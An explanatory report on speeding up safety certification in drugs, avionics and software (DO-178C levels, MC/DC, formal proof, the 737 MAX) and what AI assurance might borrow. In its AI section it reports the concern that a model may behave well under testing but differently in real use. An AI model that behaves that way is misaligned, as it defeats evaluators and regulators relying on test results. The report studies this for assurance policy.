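# How aviation, pharmaceuticals and software made safety certification faster, and what AI assurance could borrow

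## What safety certification has to show, and where the time goes

Safety certification is how a public authority decides whether a product is safe enough for people to use. New medicines, passenger aircraft and the software that flies them all go through it. The process often takes years, but over the past few decades regulators and manufacturers have found several ways to shorten it. Drug regulators approve some medicines on early measures of benefit, aviation authorities require less checking where a software failure would do less harm, and some software makers prove properties of their programs mathematically where they once relied on tests. Some of these shortcuts have worked well, while others have let through products that did not work. The record matters to anyone deciding how much checking an advanced AI model should get before release and how long it may take.

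### Assurance, certification and evidence

*Assurance* is the work of justifying confidence that a product is safe enough for a stated use. *Certification* is an authority's formal decision that the evidence from that work meets its rules. Manufacturers do most of the assurance themselves.

One example is osimertinib (brand name Tagrisso), a lung cancer drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved in 2015. Another is the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the pitch and roll of the Airbus A320 airliner. Its software had to pass certification with the aircraft.

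Before the FDA could approve osimertinib, its maker had to provide substantial evidence that the drug works and show that its benefits outweigh its risks in the intended use. Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay of the FDA described this legal standard at the workshop reported in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023).

Each catastrophic failure condition on an airliner may occur at most about once in a billion flight-hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains where this limit comes from. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. If a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft also has 10 systems, each with 10 ways to fail catastrophically,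 there are 100 failure conditions, so each one must be 100 times rarer than once in 10 million hours. No test programme can measure that rate directly, since a billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight.

So the two products need different evidence. The makers of osimertinib could give it to patients and record what happened. For flight-control software, product tests provide only part of the evidence, and much of the rest is about how the developers worked: which standards they followed, who reviewed what, and whether every requirement has corresponding code and a test. Most manufacturers of airborne software follow DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept as a way to show that software is fit for certification. The number of DO-178C objectives that apply depends on the software level, a grade from A to E for how much harm a failure could do.

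A manufacturer in some other industries would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby thinks the two approaches are closer than they look, because a standard amounts to a generic safety case whose argument was never written down. This makes it harder to save time by dropping or replacing a step, since the purpose of the step may not be recorded. For example, he finds that one test requirement for the most critical software serves at least three purposes, only one of them obvious. Writing the argument down does not guarantee that it is sound. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

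The last basic term is *independence*, which means that the people who check the evidence did not build the product and are free to find fault with it. FDA staff checked the evidence for osimertinib and could have kept the drug off the market. Avionics has more layers of checking. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, requires people outside the development team to carry out some of the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides a further layer, but it leaves much of its oversight to the manufacturers' own engineers, whom it approves. This is a conflict of interest. Rushby reports, with some sympathy, the defence that these engineers know the product better than an outsider could and that the arrangement gives the FAA far more people to do the checking.

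### Evidence, review and rework

Assurance time is the time between finishing a design and getting permission to use it. It is spent gathering evidence, waiting for review, and redoing work when the reviewer finds the evidence inadequate.

A drug's molecule is fixed by the time the first person takes it, so the time from first human trial to approval is a reasonable measure of assurance time. In *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) found a median of 8.3 years for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, with no real change over the decade. The fastest was osimertinib, which entered trials in March 2013. The FDA granted it accelerated approval 984 days later based on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or easier measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, and full approval in March 2017. In *Accelerating Drug Development*,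 a white paper from the consultancy IQVIA, Smith, Hart and colleagues found a similar median, about 8 years, for drugs approved from 2020 to 2024, excluding COVID-19 products.

Most of those years go into trials. For 2011 to 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives averages of 2.3 years for phase I (basic toxicity), 3.6 for phase II and 3.3 for phase III (safety and efficacy in patients), and 1.3 for the regulatory process. The total of 10.5 years is higher than the medians above, probably because slow programmes raise the average. Review takes about an eighth of that total. The share was similar for sotorasib, another lung cancer drug, which was developed very quickly. According to Smith and colleagues, it took about 2.5 years from first patient to application and 0.4 years in FDA review. Even if FDA review were instant, the average drug would still spend about nine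 years in trials. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the main cost of this type of regulation lies in the experiments that come before the agency's decision.

Rework is less visible than the wait and can add more time. Preliminary figures in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 show that 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed the year before won approval in the first round of review. (RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports 85% for 2025, but that figure leaves out every drug the FDA did not approve.) Brown and colleagues estimate that failing the first round added 829 days to the review, about eight times the 103 days saved by priority status, which sets a shorter deadline for review. Some drugs that failed had real defects, though, so better paperwork could not have recovered all 829 days. Experience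 with the regulator seems to help. Vertex, a drug company, took 1,043 days to win its fourth cystic fibrosis approval, compared with more than 2,000 for each earlier product.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown for high-level avionics software. Rushby notes that manufacturers keep their internal data private, and a breakdown would be hard to make anyway. The FAA certifies software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, so the software has no approval date of its own. Reviewers also check the work at set stages during development, so evidence gathering and review overlap, and a reviewer can catch a fault before other work is built on it. The workload can be counted, since DO-178B sets 66 objectives for Level A software. Rushby concludes that the standard removes coding errors effectively but "at great cost".

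Most of the known ways to save time go after the evidence, which is where most of the time is, at least for drugs.

| Device | Part of assurance time it attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer checks on software whose failure would do less harm | Gathering evidence |
| Mathematical proof in place of some tests | Gathering evidence, and rework if the proof exposes errors early |
| Credit for evidence that a regulator has already accepted | Gathering evidence, and repeat review of the same material |
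| Approval on a surrogate endpoint | Gathering evidence, some of which moves to after approval |
| Overlapping trial phases | The gaps between one round of evidence and the next |
| Priority review, or review in instalments | Waiting for review |
| Confirmatory trials and withdrawal | None: they limit the damage when an early approval was wrong |

### How to tell whether a faster process is still rigorous

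Rigor is harder to measure than speed, but it helps to ask how often the process grants false approvals, who checks independently, and how fast someone finds and reverses an error.

A false approval is permission for a product that is unsafe or does not work. No process eliminates false approvals. "We must be comfortable with a failure rate," Peter Stein of the FDA said of accelerated approval at the National Academies workshop. It is more useful to compare the fast route's rate of false approvals with the slow route's, which requires somebody to keep collecting data after approval. Without such data, a good safety record can mislead. In 2011 Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. (The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software played a part, came in 2018 and 2019.) Yet from lesser accidents and incidents he estimated that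 recent software was failing perhaps once every 10 million flight-hours or more often, a hundred times the target rate for a catastrophic failure condition. The comparison is loose because not every software failure is catastrophic, but it shows that an absence of crashes is weak evidence of safety.

A checker's independence should be judged by what the checker can see and whether it can refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the power to refuse reinforce each other. A firm runs its trials the way the regulator wants because it needs the results to get its product approved, so a regulator without a veto would lose much of its influence over the tests. A veto is also of little use to a checker who doesn't know the product. This is why Rushby worries about the outsourcing of aircraft software to firms whose FAA-approved engineers are outside consultants and may know less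 about the system they are reviewing.

The A320 recall shows how quickly an error can be corrected. On 30 October 2025 an aircraft, apparently a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark, descended without any command for several seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order. It covered around 6,000 aircraft and required airlines to fit a serviceable computer before the first flight on 30 November, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* identifies the vulnerable software as version L104. Industry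 sources told The National (2025) that the remedy for about two thirds of the aircraft was to return to the previous version. However, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list points out in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that EASA's order refers to replacing or modifying the computer.

This was possible because the error was obvious, the authority could ground the fleet, and airlines had an older version to return to. But the 29 days count only from the flight that exposed the flaw. L104 had passed certification, and passengers had been flying with it since it entered service.

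Drugs rarely fail so visibly. A cancer patient who gets worse on a useless drug looks much like a patient whose cancer has progressed, so it usually takes another trial to tell the difference, and those trials run late. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

### What is different about an AI model

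A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, and developers replace such models within months. An assurance process that took 8.3 years, the median for drug development, would finish long after the model had gone out of use, and even the 984 days that osimertinib took would be far too long.

AI developers may be less willing than drug companies to wait for a slow certification process. Delay is expensive for drug companies too. Brown and colleagues note that vouchers for a review about 120 days shorter have sold for $100 million or more, nearly $1 million a day. Drug companies accept the delay because an unapproved drug is hard to sell. Carpenter and Ezell describe how insurers will not pay for it and licensed providers work from lists of recognised products. An AI developer who skips a slow process faces few such obstacles, and may have a rival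 who has already skipped it. A state that sees itself in a race with another state has the same temptation. The realistic alternative to quick assurance may then be no assurance at all. That is a reason to look for faster methods, but not to accept weak ones, since a certificate that means little can also encourage people to use a dangerous model.

Three differences between an AI model and the older products largely determine which methods carry over. The first is that the model changes often. A Tagrisso tablet contains the same molecule that was tested in the trials, and an A320 computer runs a numbered version of its software. But a developer or customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to new tools, and either step can change what it does. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say what counts as a new product needing approval. It also makes it hard to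 pool evidence or reuse it for a new model, since a thousand incident reports are informative only if they concern roughly the same system.

An AI model also has no complete specification to check against. Even in aviation, which relies heavily on written requirements, Rushby finds that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. A drug has no complete specification either, but doctors know what a better outcome would be and toxicologists know which harms to look for, such as liver damage. Nobody can write a full list of harms for a general-purpose model. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly try what they have already imagined, and Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the bank regulators whose stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. This gap limits mathematical proof most,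 because a proof can only establish a property that someone has stated.

Finally, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it, whereas a tumour does not shrink because a trial is under way. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage good behaviour in tests that does not carry over to real use. They see some promise in methods that examine a model's internal workings. They argue that several of the conditions approval regulation depends on are not yet in place for AI, but they do not claim that such regulation is impossible. Nearly every device in the table above depends on test results, however early or partial, reflecting the behaviour that users will later meet. If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, running more tests of the same kind will not fix the problem.

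## Matching the depth of software checks to the severity of failure

Aviation authorities decide how much checking software needs based on what would happen if it failed. Software that could bring down the aircraft has to meet all of DO-178C's objectives, while software for seat-back films doesn't have to meet any. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on judging the severity correctly. Boeing misjudged the severity of a software failure on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

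### From hazard assessment to certificate

Before anyone writes code, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment under a separate guideline, ARP4754B, as LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* explains. For each function of the aircraft, such as managing fuel, they work out how it could fail and how badly that would affect the aircraft and the people in it. Rushby points out that losing a function is often less serious than having it do the wrong thing or act when it shouldn't. If the consequences are too severe, the engineers change the design, for example by adding a backup system.

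US and European rules limit how often each failure condition may happen, according to its severity. The limit of once in a billion flight-hours applies only to catastrophic conditions. For hazardous conditions the limit is once in 10 million flight-hours, and for major ones it is once in 100,000. The rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely.

The software then gets a level that matches the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The objective counts and coverage rules below come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025).

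| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 | Every condition must be shown to matter |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major: much harder work for the crew, distress for passengers | 62 | 8 | Every statement must run |
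| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 5 | No rule |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No rule |

The independence counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Other tables give 30, 18, 5 and 2 for Levels A to D, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the counts fall steeply in both versions.

Most of the reduction in objectives comes between Levels C and D. Level B has two fewer objectives than Level A, and Level C has seven fewer than Level B, but Level D has 36 fewer than Level C. At Level D the objectives for checking source code no longer apply, according to *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020). Developers test the finished program against its top-level requirements and can largely ignore its internal structure. Level B requires less work than Level A mainly because fewer tasks need a second person and the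 tests don't have to exercise the code as thoroughly.

This kind of grading depends on each program having a known function. Engineers can say how a fuel computer's failure could affect an aircraft because they know what the computer is connected to. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed function, so a regulator copying the scheme would probably have to grade each use separately.

Once the level is settled, the developer writes five plans. The main one, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, states the software's level and how the developer will meet the objectives. The others cover development, verification, version control and quality assurance. If the developer shows the authority these plans early, the authority can object to a method before the developer has spent a year producing evidence with it. Developers can also propose an alternative to DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne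 Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as an acceptable way to comply, but not the only one.

Developers next write requirements at two levels. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and trace the code and tests back to the requirement. Some requirements emerge only during design and don't come from a higher-level requirement. Developers send these back to the safety engineers, because the original hazard assessment didn't cover them.

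Throughout this process, reviewers verify the requirements, design and code, and testers write tests from the requirements. DO-178C also lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proof and count work done by tools that have themselves passed a check. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes four stages at which an approved reviewer audits the evidence. At the end, the developer summarizes what it did, and the authority makes its decision on the aircraft as a whole.

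### Why the software gets no failure probability

DO-178C doesn't assign failure rates to software. Tables of software levels often list permitted failure rates beside the levels, but those rates apply to failure conditions of the aircraft. The tables therefore give the misleading impression that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out by running a few hundred of them. Software does not wear out, but it fails every time it meets a situation that its developers got wrong. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, say that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not work for software, and that nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality. The standard therefore requires evidence that the software is correct, and more of it at higher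 levels.

This leaves a puzzle, which Rushby says has received scant attention. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower rate of failure? His answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, starts from the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Extra checking can raise that chance even though it measures no failure rate. The chance of failure then has two parts:

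P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect)

Industries differ in which term they require evidence for. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first term to 1, and require enough random testing to show that the second is below 1 in 1,000. At 95% confidence, that takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure. If they accepted that careful development lowers the first term to 1 in 10, the tests would only have to show that the second is below 1 in 100, which takes about 300 runs.

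Aviation does the opposite. It assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the first term, the chance that the software is imperfect, would have to be about one in a billion for Level A. Rushby doubts that it is. He estimates that recent software fails about once in 10 million flight-hours, and supposes that the heavy testing of whole aircraft, for which developers claim no credit under the standard, has pushed the second term below 1 in 1,000. On those figures, the chance that Level A software is imperfect could be around 1 in 10,000. The calculation is rough, since it mixes failures per hour with failures per use, but it suggests that other safeguards provide some of the safety that people credit to the standard.

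### How four tests can replace eight

The strictest coverage rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies only to Level A. A condition is a single true-or-false item, and a decision combines conditions with words such as "and" and "or". The tests must show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision.

Suppose a warning must sound when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, or when the pilot presses a test button. These three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough to satisfy the rule.

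| Test | A: low | B: gear up | C: button pressed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | True | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy the weaker rule for Level B, because the warning sounds in one and not in the other. But both would still pass if the programmer had left out the test button.

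A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests under MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Ten conditions need a minimum of 11 tests instead of 1,024. With 36 conditions, running every combination at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years. Hayhurst and colleagues report that Level A software from five airborne systems contained about 20,000 logical expressions. Four fifths had a single condition, for which MC/DC adds no tests, while 77 had more than ten and two had 36 or more.

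Tests can satisfy the rule even when the decision is coded wrongly. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "A and (B or C)". The test button now works only when the aircraft is low. All four tests above still give the expected results and still satisfy MC/DC on the faulty code. Pressing the button at high altitude would have revealed the mistake. Wrong numbers can also go undetected. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the software must check whether a value is at most 5,000. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy the rule, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 500.

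Meeting the rule also doesn't show whether any code is missing, so testers must derive their tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or the code should not be there. Writing a test from the code itself would bring the figure up to 100%, but it would not show that the code does what it should. If a requirement is wrong, code that implements it correctly can still pass every test.

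In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tried the rule on the software that pointed HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. They first tested about 6,000 lines of code against the specification, then measured coverage and added tests to fill the gaps. Most of the code that the first tests had not run was for handling errors. One gap led them to a fault in how the software recorded whether the solar panels had opened. The developers had changed the record from one digit to four, but parts of the program still expected one, so the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's balance. The effect was too small to notice in the earlier simulations.

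This is good evidence for measuring coverage, but weaker evidence for the strictest rule, MC/DC. Dupuy and Leveson conclude that a less strict rule would not have been enough. However, the one problem that only MC/DC exposed turned out to be harmless, and they concede that the Level B rule could also have caught the solar-panel fault.

### What it costs and whether it works

There seem to be no reliable public figures for the cost of each level, and most of the available evidence concerns MC/DC. On HETE-2, measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of total testing time. MC/DC itself added little to that, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

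Some of the expense may come from how companies organise the work. Umer compared two similar projects at an aerospace company. One finished each stage before starting the next, as is traditional, and the other worked in short cycles with a certification specialist involved throughout. The second project needed 76% less effort per requirement and fixed defects 78% faster, while still meeting the Level A objectives, although it had to repeat some verification in each cycle. A comparison of two projects at one company can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people who used it, and such a large reduction in effort needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on it. The reduction is at least plausible, because DO-178C specifies what developers must show but lets them choose how to work.

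The people who wrote DO-178C were satisfied with the balance between effort and confidence in the previous version, DO-178B. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, reports that they set out to update it "without raising the bar". They also published a reason for each objective in a companion document, which partly answers Rushby's complaint that nobody had recorded the purpose of each step. They had meant to write the reasons first and use them to settle arguments about the text, but these came too late.

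It is harder to say whether the standard deserves the credit for aviation's safety record. Graydon and Holloway, both of NASA, write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what it would mean for them to work. Nobody has built a fleet of airliners without the standard to serve as a control group.

Rushby offers several other explanations for the good record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and regulators use the lessons in later rules. Airliners resemble one another and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow-moving standard can keep up. Few companies build these systems, most have done it for decades, and Airbus and Boeing have traditionally watched their suppliers closely. If these habits explain most of the record, another industry could adopt all 71 objectives and get much less safety from them. I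 think this is the biggest reason for caution about copying DO-178C for AI, where products change within months and the companies have no comparable history.

### Letting the manufacturer's own staff approve the work

The FAA delegates much of its oversight to manufacturers' own engineers. It authorises them to declare on its behalf that a design meets a particular rule. Rushby contrasts this with Europe, where the authorities charge manufacturers for their services.

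For decades the FAA appointed such engineers one by one, and they answered directly to it. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, a broader arrangement in which the FAA authorises a company and the company picks and manages the staff. Boeing has held one since 2009. By the time of the MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under it, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

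Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much time delegation saves, but judging by those numbers, it is probably a lot. Without it, the work of 1,500 people would have to wait for a much smaller group, or the FAA would have to hire engineers it would struggle to pay. The weakness is that the manufacturer controls the careers of the people checking its work. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated staff, which congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

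### How Boeing misjudged the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

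Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. It based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, pull back on the controls, correct the tail with a switch and, if necessary, cut power to the motor that moved it.

Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail directly, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had not reproduced the sensor fault that would cause such a movement. In the real flights, the same fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, which the pilots in Boeing's tests had not faced. According to the House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than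 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a version of MCAS that relied on one sensor. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but because Boeing rated the failure as only major, MCAS could act on one without checking the other.

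Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. The first version activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed a second signal that the aircraft was turning or pulling up hard, and could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after finding similar handling problems at low speed in flight tests, Boeing dropped the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Its engineers judged that the original rating still applied.

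The FAA never properly reviewed the change. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the agency formal documents describing it. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the new version, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots would need did not. In the same year as the expansion, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The safety of the function therefore depended on a quick response from pilots who did not know it existed. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and never assessed it as a complete function. By late 2016 the agency had also delegated most of the programme's certification plans to Boeing.

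More software testing would probably not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, since MCAS did what its requirements specified. The mistake was in the hazard assessment, which comes before DO-178C applies. This fits Rushby's earlier finding that flight software fails because of bad requirements.

Correcting the error also took far longer than in the A320 recall. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to such a failure. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second.

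### What changed after the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must also train in a simulator for a failure.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For critical features of an airliner's design, the FAA may no longer delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has itself checked the assessment's assumptions about pilots. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about such systems, and the FAA must approve each new member of a company's delegated staff. The Act also bans managers from interfering with that staff's work. The provision on assumptions seems the best targeted, because it makes the FAA check the kind of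 assumption Boeing got wrong and still leaves routine findings to the company.

The ban on interference is harder to enforce. An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated staff had made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and lay-off rankings. Congress has also loosened the Act's requirement that new airliners have a modern crew-alerting system after a set deadline. In December 2022 it exempted two further versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, in return for other safety improvements.

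The FAA has since adjusted how much it delegates to Boeing according to how the company performs. In 2019 it took back responsibility for issuing the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. In 2022 it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years instead of the five that Boeing wanted. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. It renewed the authorisation for another three years in 2025, and from late September that year it let Boeing issue some of the delivery certificates again, in alternate weeks. In October it raised the production cap to 42.

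Boeing's attempt to move quickly ended up delaying it by years. The first version of the MAX received its certificate in March 2017, about 13 months after its first flight. The MAX 7 first flew in March 2018 and still had no certificate at the end of 2025. An unrelated fault in the engine anti-ice system caused part of that delay, but the grounding and the closer scrutiny that followed caused much of the rest.

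## Replacing software tests with mathematical proof in aircraft certification

A mathematical proof covers every input, whereas a test checks only the inputs the tester chose. That is how the four tests in the landing-gear example above missed the misplaced brackets. The correct and faulty versions of that code give different results for two of the eight input combinations, so an attempt to prove the faulty version correct will fail. Since 2011, aviation's software standards have let developers use such proofs in place of some tests. Airbus started earlier, and by 2020 its proof-based process was mandatory for new avionics software that it develops in-house. The savings are hard to judge because nearly all the figures come from companies that use or sell the tools.

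### What DO-333 allows

Formal methods prove mathematically that a program or design has a stated property for all inputs covered by the stated assumptions. DO-178B mentioned them only briefly, as a possible alternative to the usual checks. DO-178C came with a supplement, DO-333, that explains how developers can count them toward certification. DO-333 accepts only *sound* methods, which never show a property as true when it might be false. A sound tool may still fail to prove something that is true, which wastes engineers' time but doesn't let a fault through.

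In a deductive proof, engineers state what each function must do, and a tool tries to prove that the code does it. Another technique, abstract interpretation, works with ranges of values. If a speed lies between 0 and 400, for instance, the tool can show that doubling it never gives a number too big for the computer to store. Abstract interpretation needs less human input than deductive proof but can produce many false alarms. DO-333 also covers model checking, which explores every state a design can reach.

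DO-178C normally requires tests to show that the finished program meets its high-level and low-level requirements, with both normal and abnormal inputs. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains that developers may now use proof for any of these purposes, and also to calculate the longest time a program could take or the most memory it could need.

Measures of test coverage such as MC/DC don't apply to a proof, because a proof doesn't run the code. But measuring coverage also helps testers find missing requirements and code that isn't tied to any requirement, so DO-333 replaces it with four other objectives.

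| Objective | What the developer must show | How Airbus does it |
|---|---|---|
| Each requirement is fully covered | The proof holds for all inputs, and every assumption behind it is justified | Proves each property and checks each assumption |
| The set of requirements is complete | Every input condition has a specified output, and every output has specified conditions | A tool looks for inputs with no specified behaviour, and engineers review the outputs |
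| No unintended data flow | Outputs depend only on the inputs that the design names | A tool extracts the data flow from the code, and engineers compare it with the design |
| No extraneous code | All the code serves a requirement | A reviewer searches by hand for code that can never run |

The completeness objective is weaker than its name suggests, because a tool can find an input with no specified output but can't discover that the aircraft needs a function nobody thought of.

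Some tests have to remain because a proof about source code doesn't show that the program works on the real processor with real timing. Brown, Delseny and colleagues described DO-333 in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* while they were helping to draft it, and they expected testing always to be mandatory. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues give another reason in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. Airbus often develops a new aircraft's computers and software at the same time, and running software tests on the new computers also exposes hardware faults. If proof replaced most of those tests, engineers would have to find the hardware faults some other way.

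### How Airbus proves a function

Airbus calls its method unit proof, after the unit testing it replaces. In unit testing, an engineer reads the low-level requirement for a single function and works out by hand what the function should do for chosen inputs. Colleagues then review the tests.

Unit proof starts earlier, during detailed design. An engineer writes the low-level requirement as a contract, which states what must be true when the function starts (the precondition), what must be true when it ends (the postcondition), and which data it may use. An engineer then writes the function in the programming language C and gives the code and the contract to a proof tool. Airbus first used Caveat and later moved to Frama-C, from the French research organisation CEA.

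The tool starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the code. Suppose the last line sets x to y + 1, and the postcondition is that x is greater than 10. Then y must be greater than 9 before that line runs. The tool repeats this step until it has a formula that must be true when the function starts. A second program, a theorem prover, then tries to show that the precondition guarantees the formula.

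The tool often can't determine how many times a loop will run, so the engineer supplies a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. For a loop that searches a list for its largest value, the invariant could be that the stored value is the largest of those examined so far.

When a proof fails, an engineer has to find out why. The code or the contract may be wrong, or the formula may be true but too hard for the prover. In that last case, the engineer can break the formula into smaller pieces in an interactive editor. The tool saves these steps and repeats them the next time it runs the proof.

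Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, give a real contract from Airbus software that controls a device for moving data around memory. The function reports whether a transfer has finished. It reads a status register, a 32-bit number in which one bit means that the device is busy and another that an error has occurred. In simplified form, the contract is:

| Busy bit | Error bit | The function must return |
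|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | "Busy" |
| 0 | 1 | "Error" |
| 0 | 0 | "OK" |

The function must also read the register exactly once. The device can change the register at any time, so a function that read it twice could mix information from two different moments.

Frama-C automatically proved that the C code meets this contract. The proof covers all 4.3 billion values the register can hold, while a tester might try three or four. But it doesn't show that the contract names the right bits. If the engineers had misread the device's data sheet and swapped the two bits, the contract and the code could contain the same mistake, and the proof would still succeed.

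### From source code to machine code

Unit proof applies to the C source code, but the aircraft runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the source. A faulty compiler could turn correct source code into a faulty program. Tests cover this risk because they run the machine code. DO-333 therefore requires developers who prove properties of source code to show that the machine code still has them.

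One approach is to trace the machine code back to the source. Developers use only language features that are easy to trace, and compiler settings that keep the program's structure recognisable. *Formal Analysis and Verification of Airborne Software Based on DO-333* (2020) describes a version of this for an air data computer, which calculates flight data from sensor readings. The researchers analysed a minimal set of the program's code structures rather than the whole program.

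Souyris and colleagues considered two alternatives for Airbus. In translation validation, a separate tool checks the compiler's output every time the compiler runs. With a verified compiler, the developers prove once that the machine code it produces will behave as the source code does.

Airbus chose CompCert, a verified compiler from the French research institute INRIA and the company AbsInt. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues reported in 2018 that Airbus was moving it into operational projects after several years of trials. With CompCert, Airbus can let the compiler optimise Level A software, even though optimisation normally makes the machine code harder to trace. It can also skip the comparison of source and machine code that Level A usually requires. This saves work on every program Airbus compiles this way, because the proof of the compiler doesn't have to be repeated.

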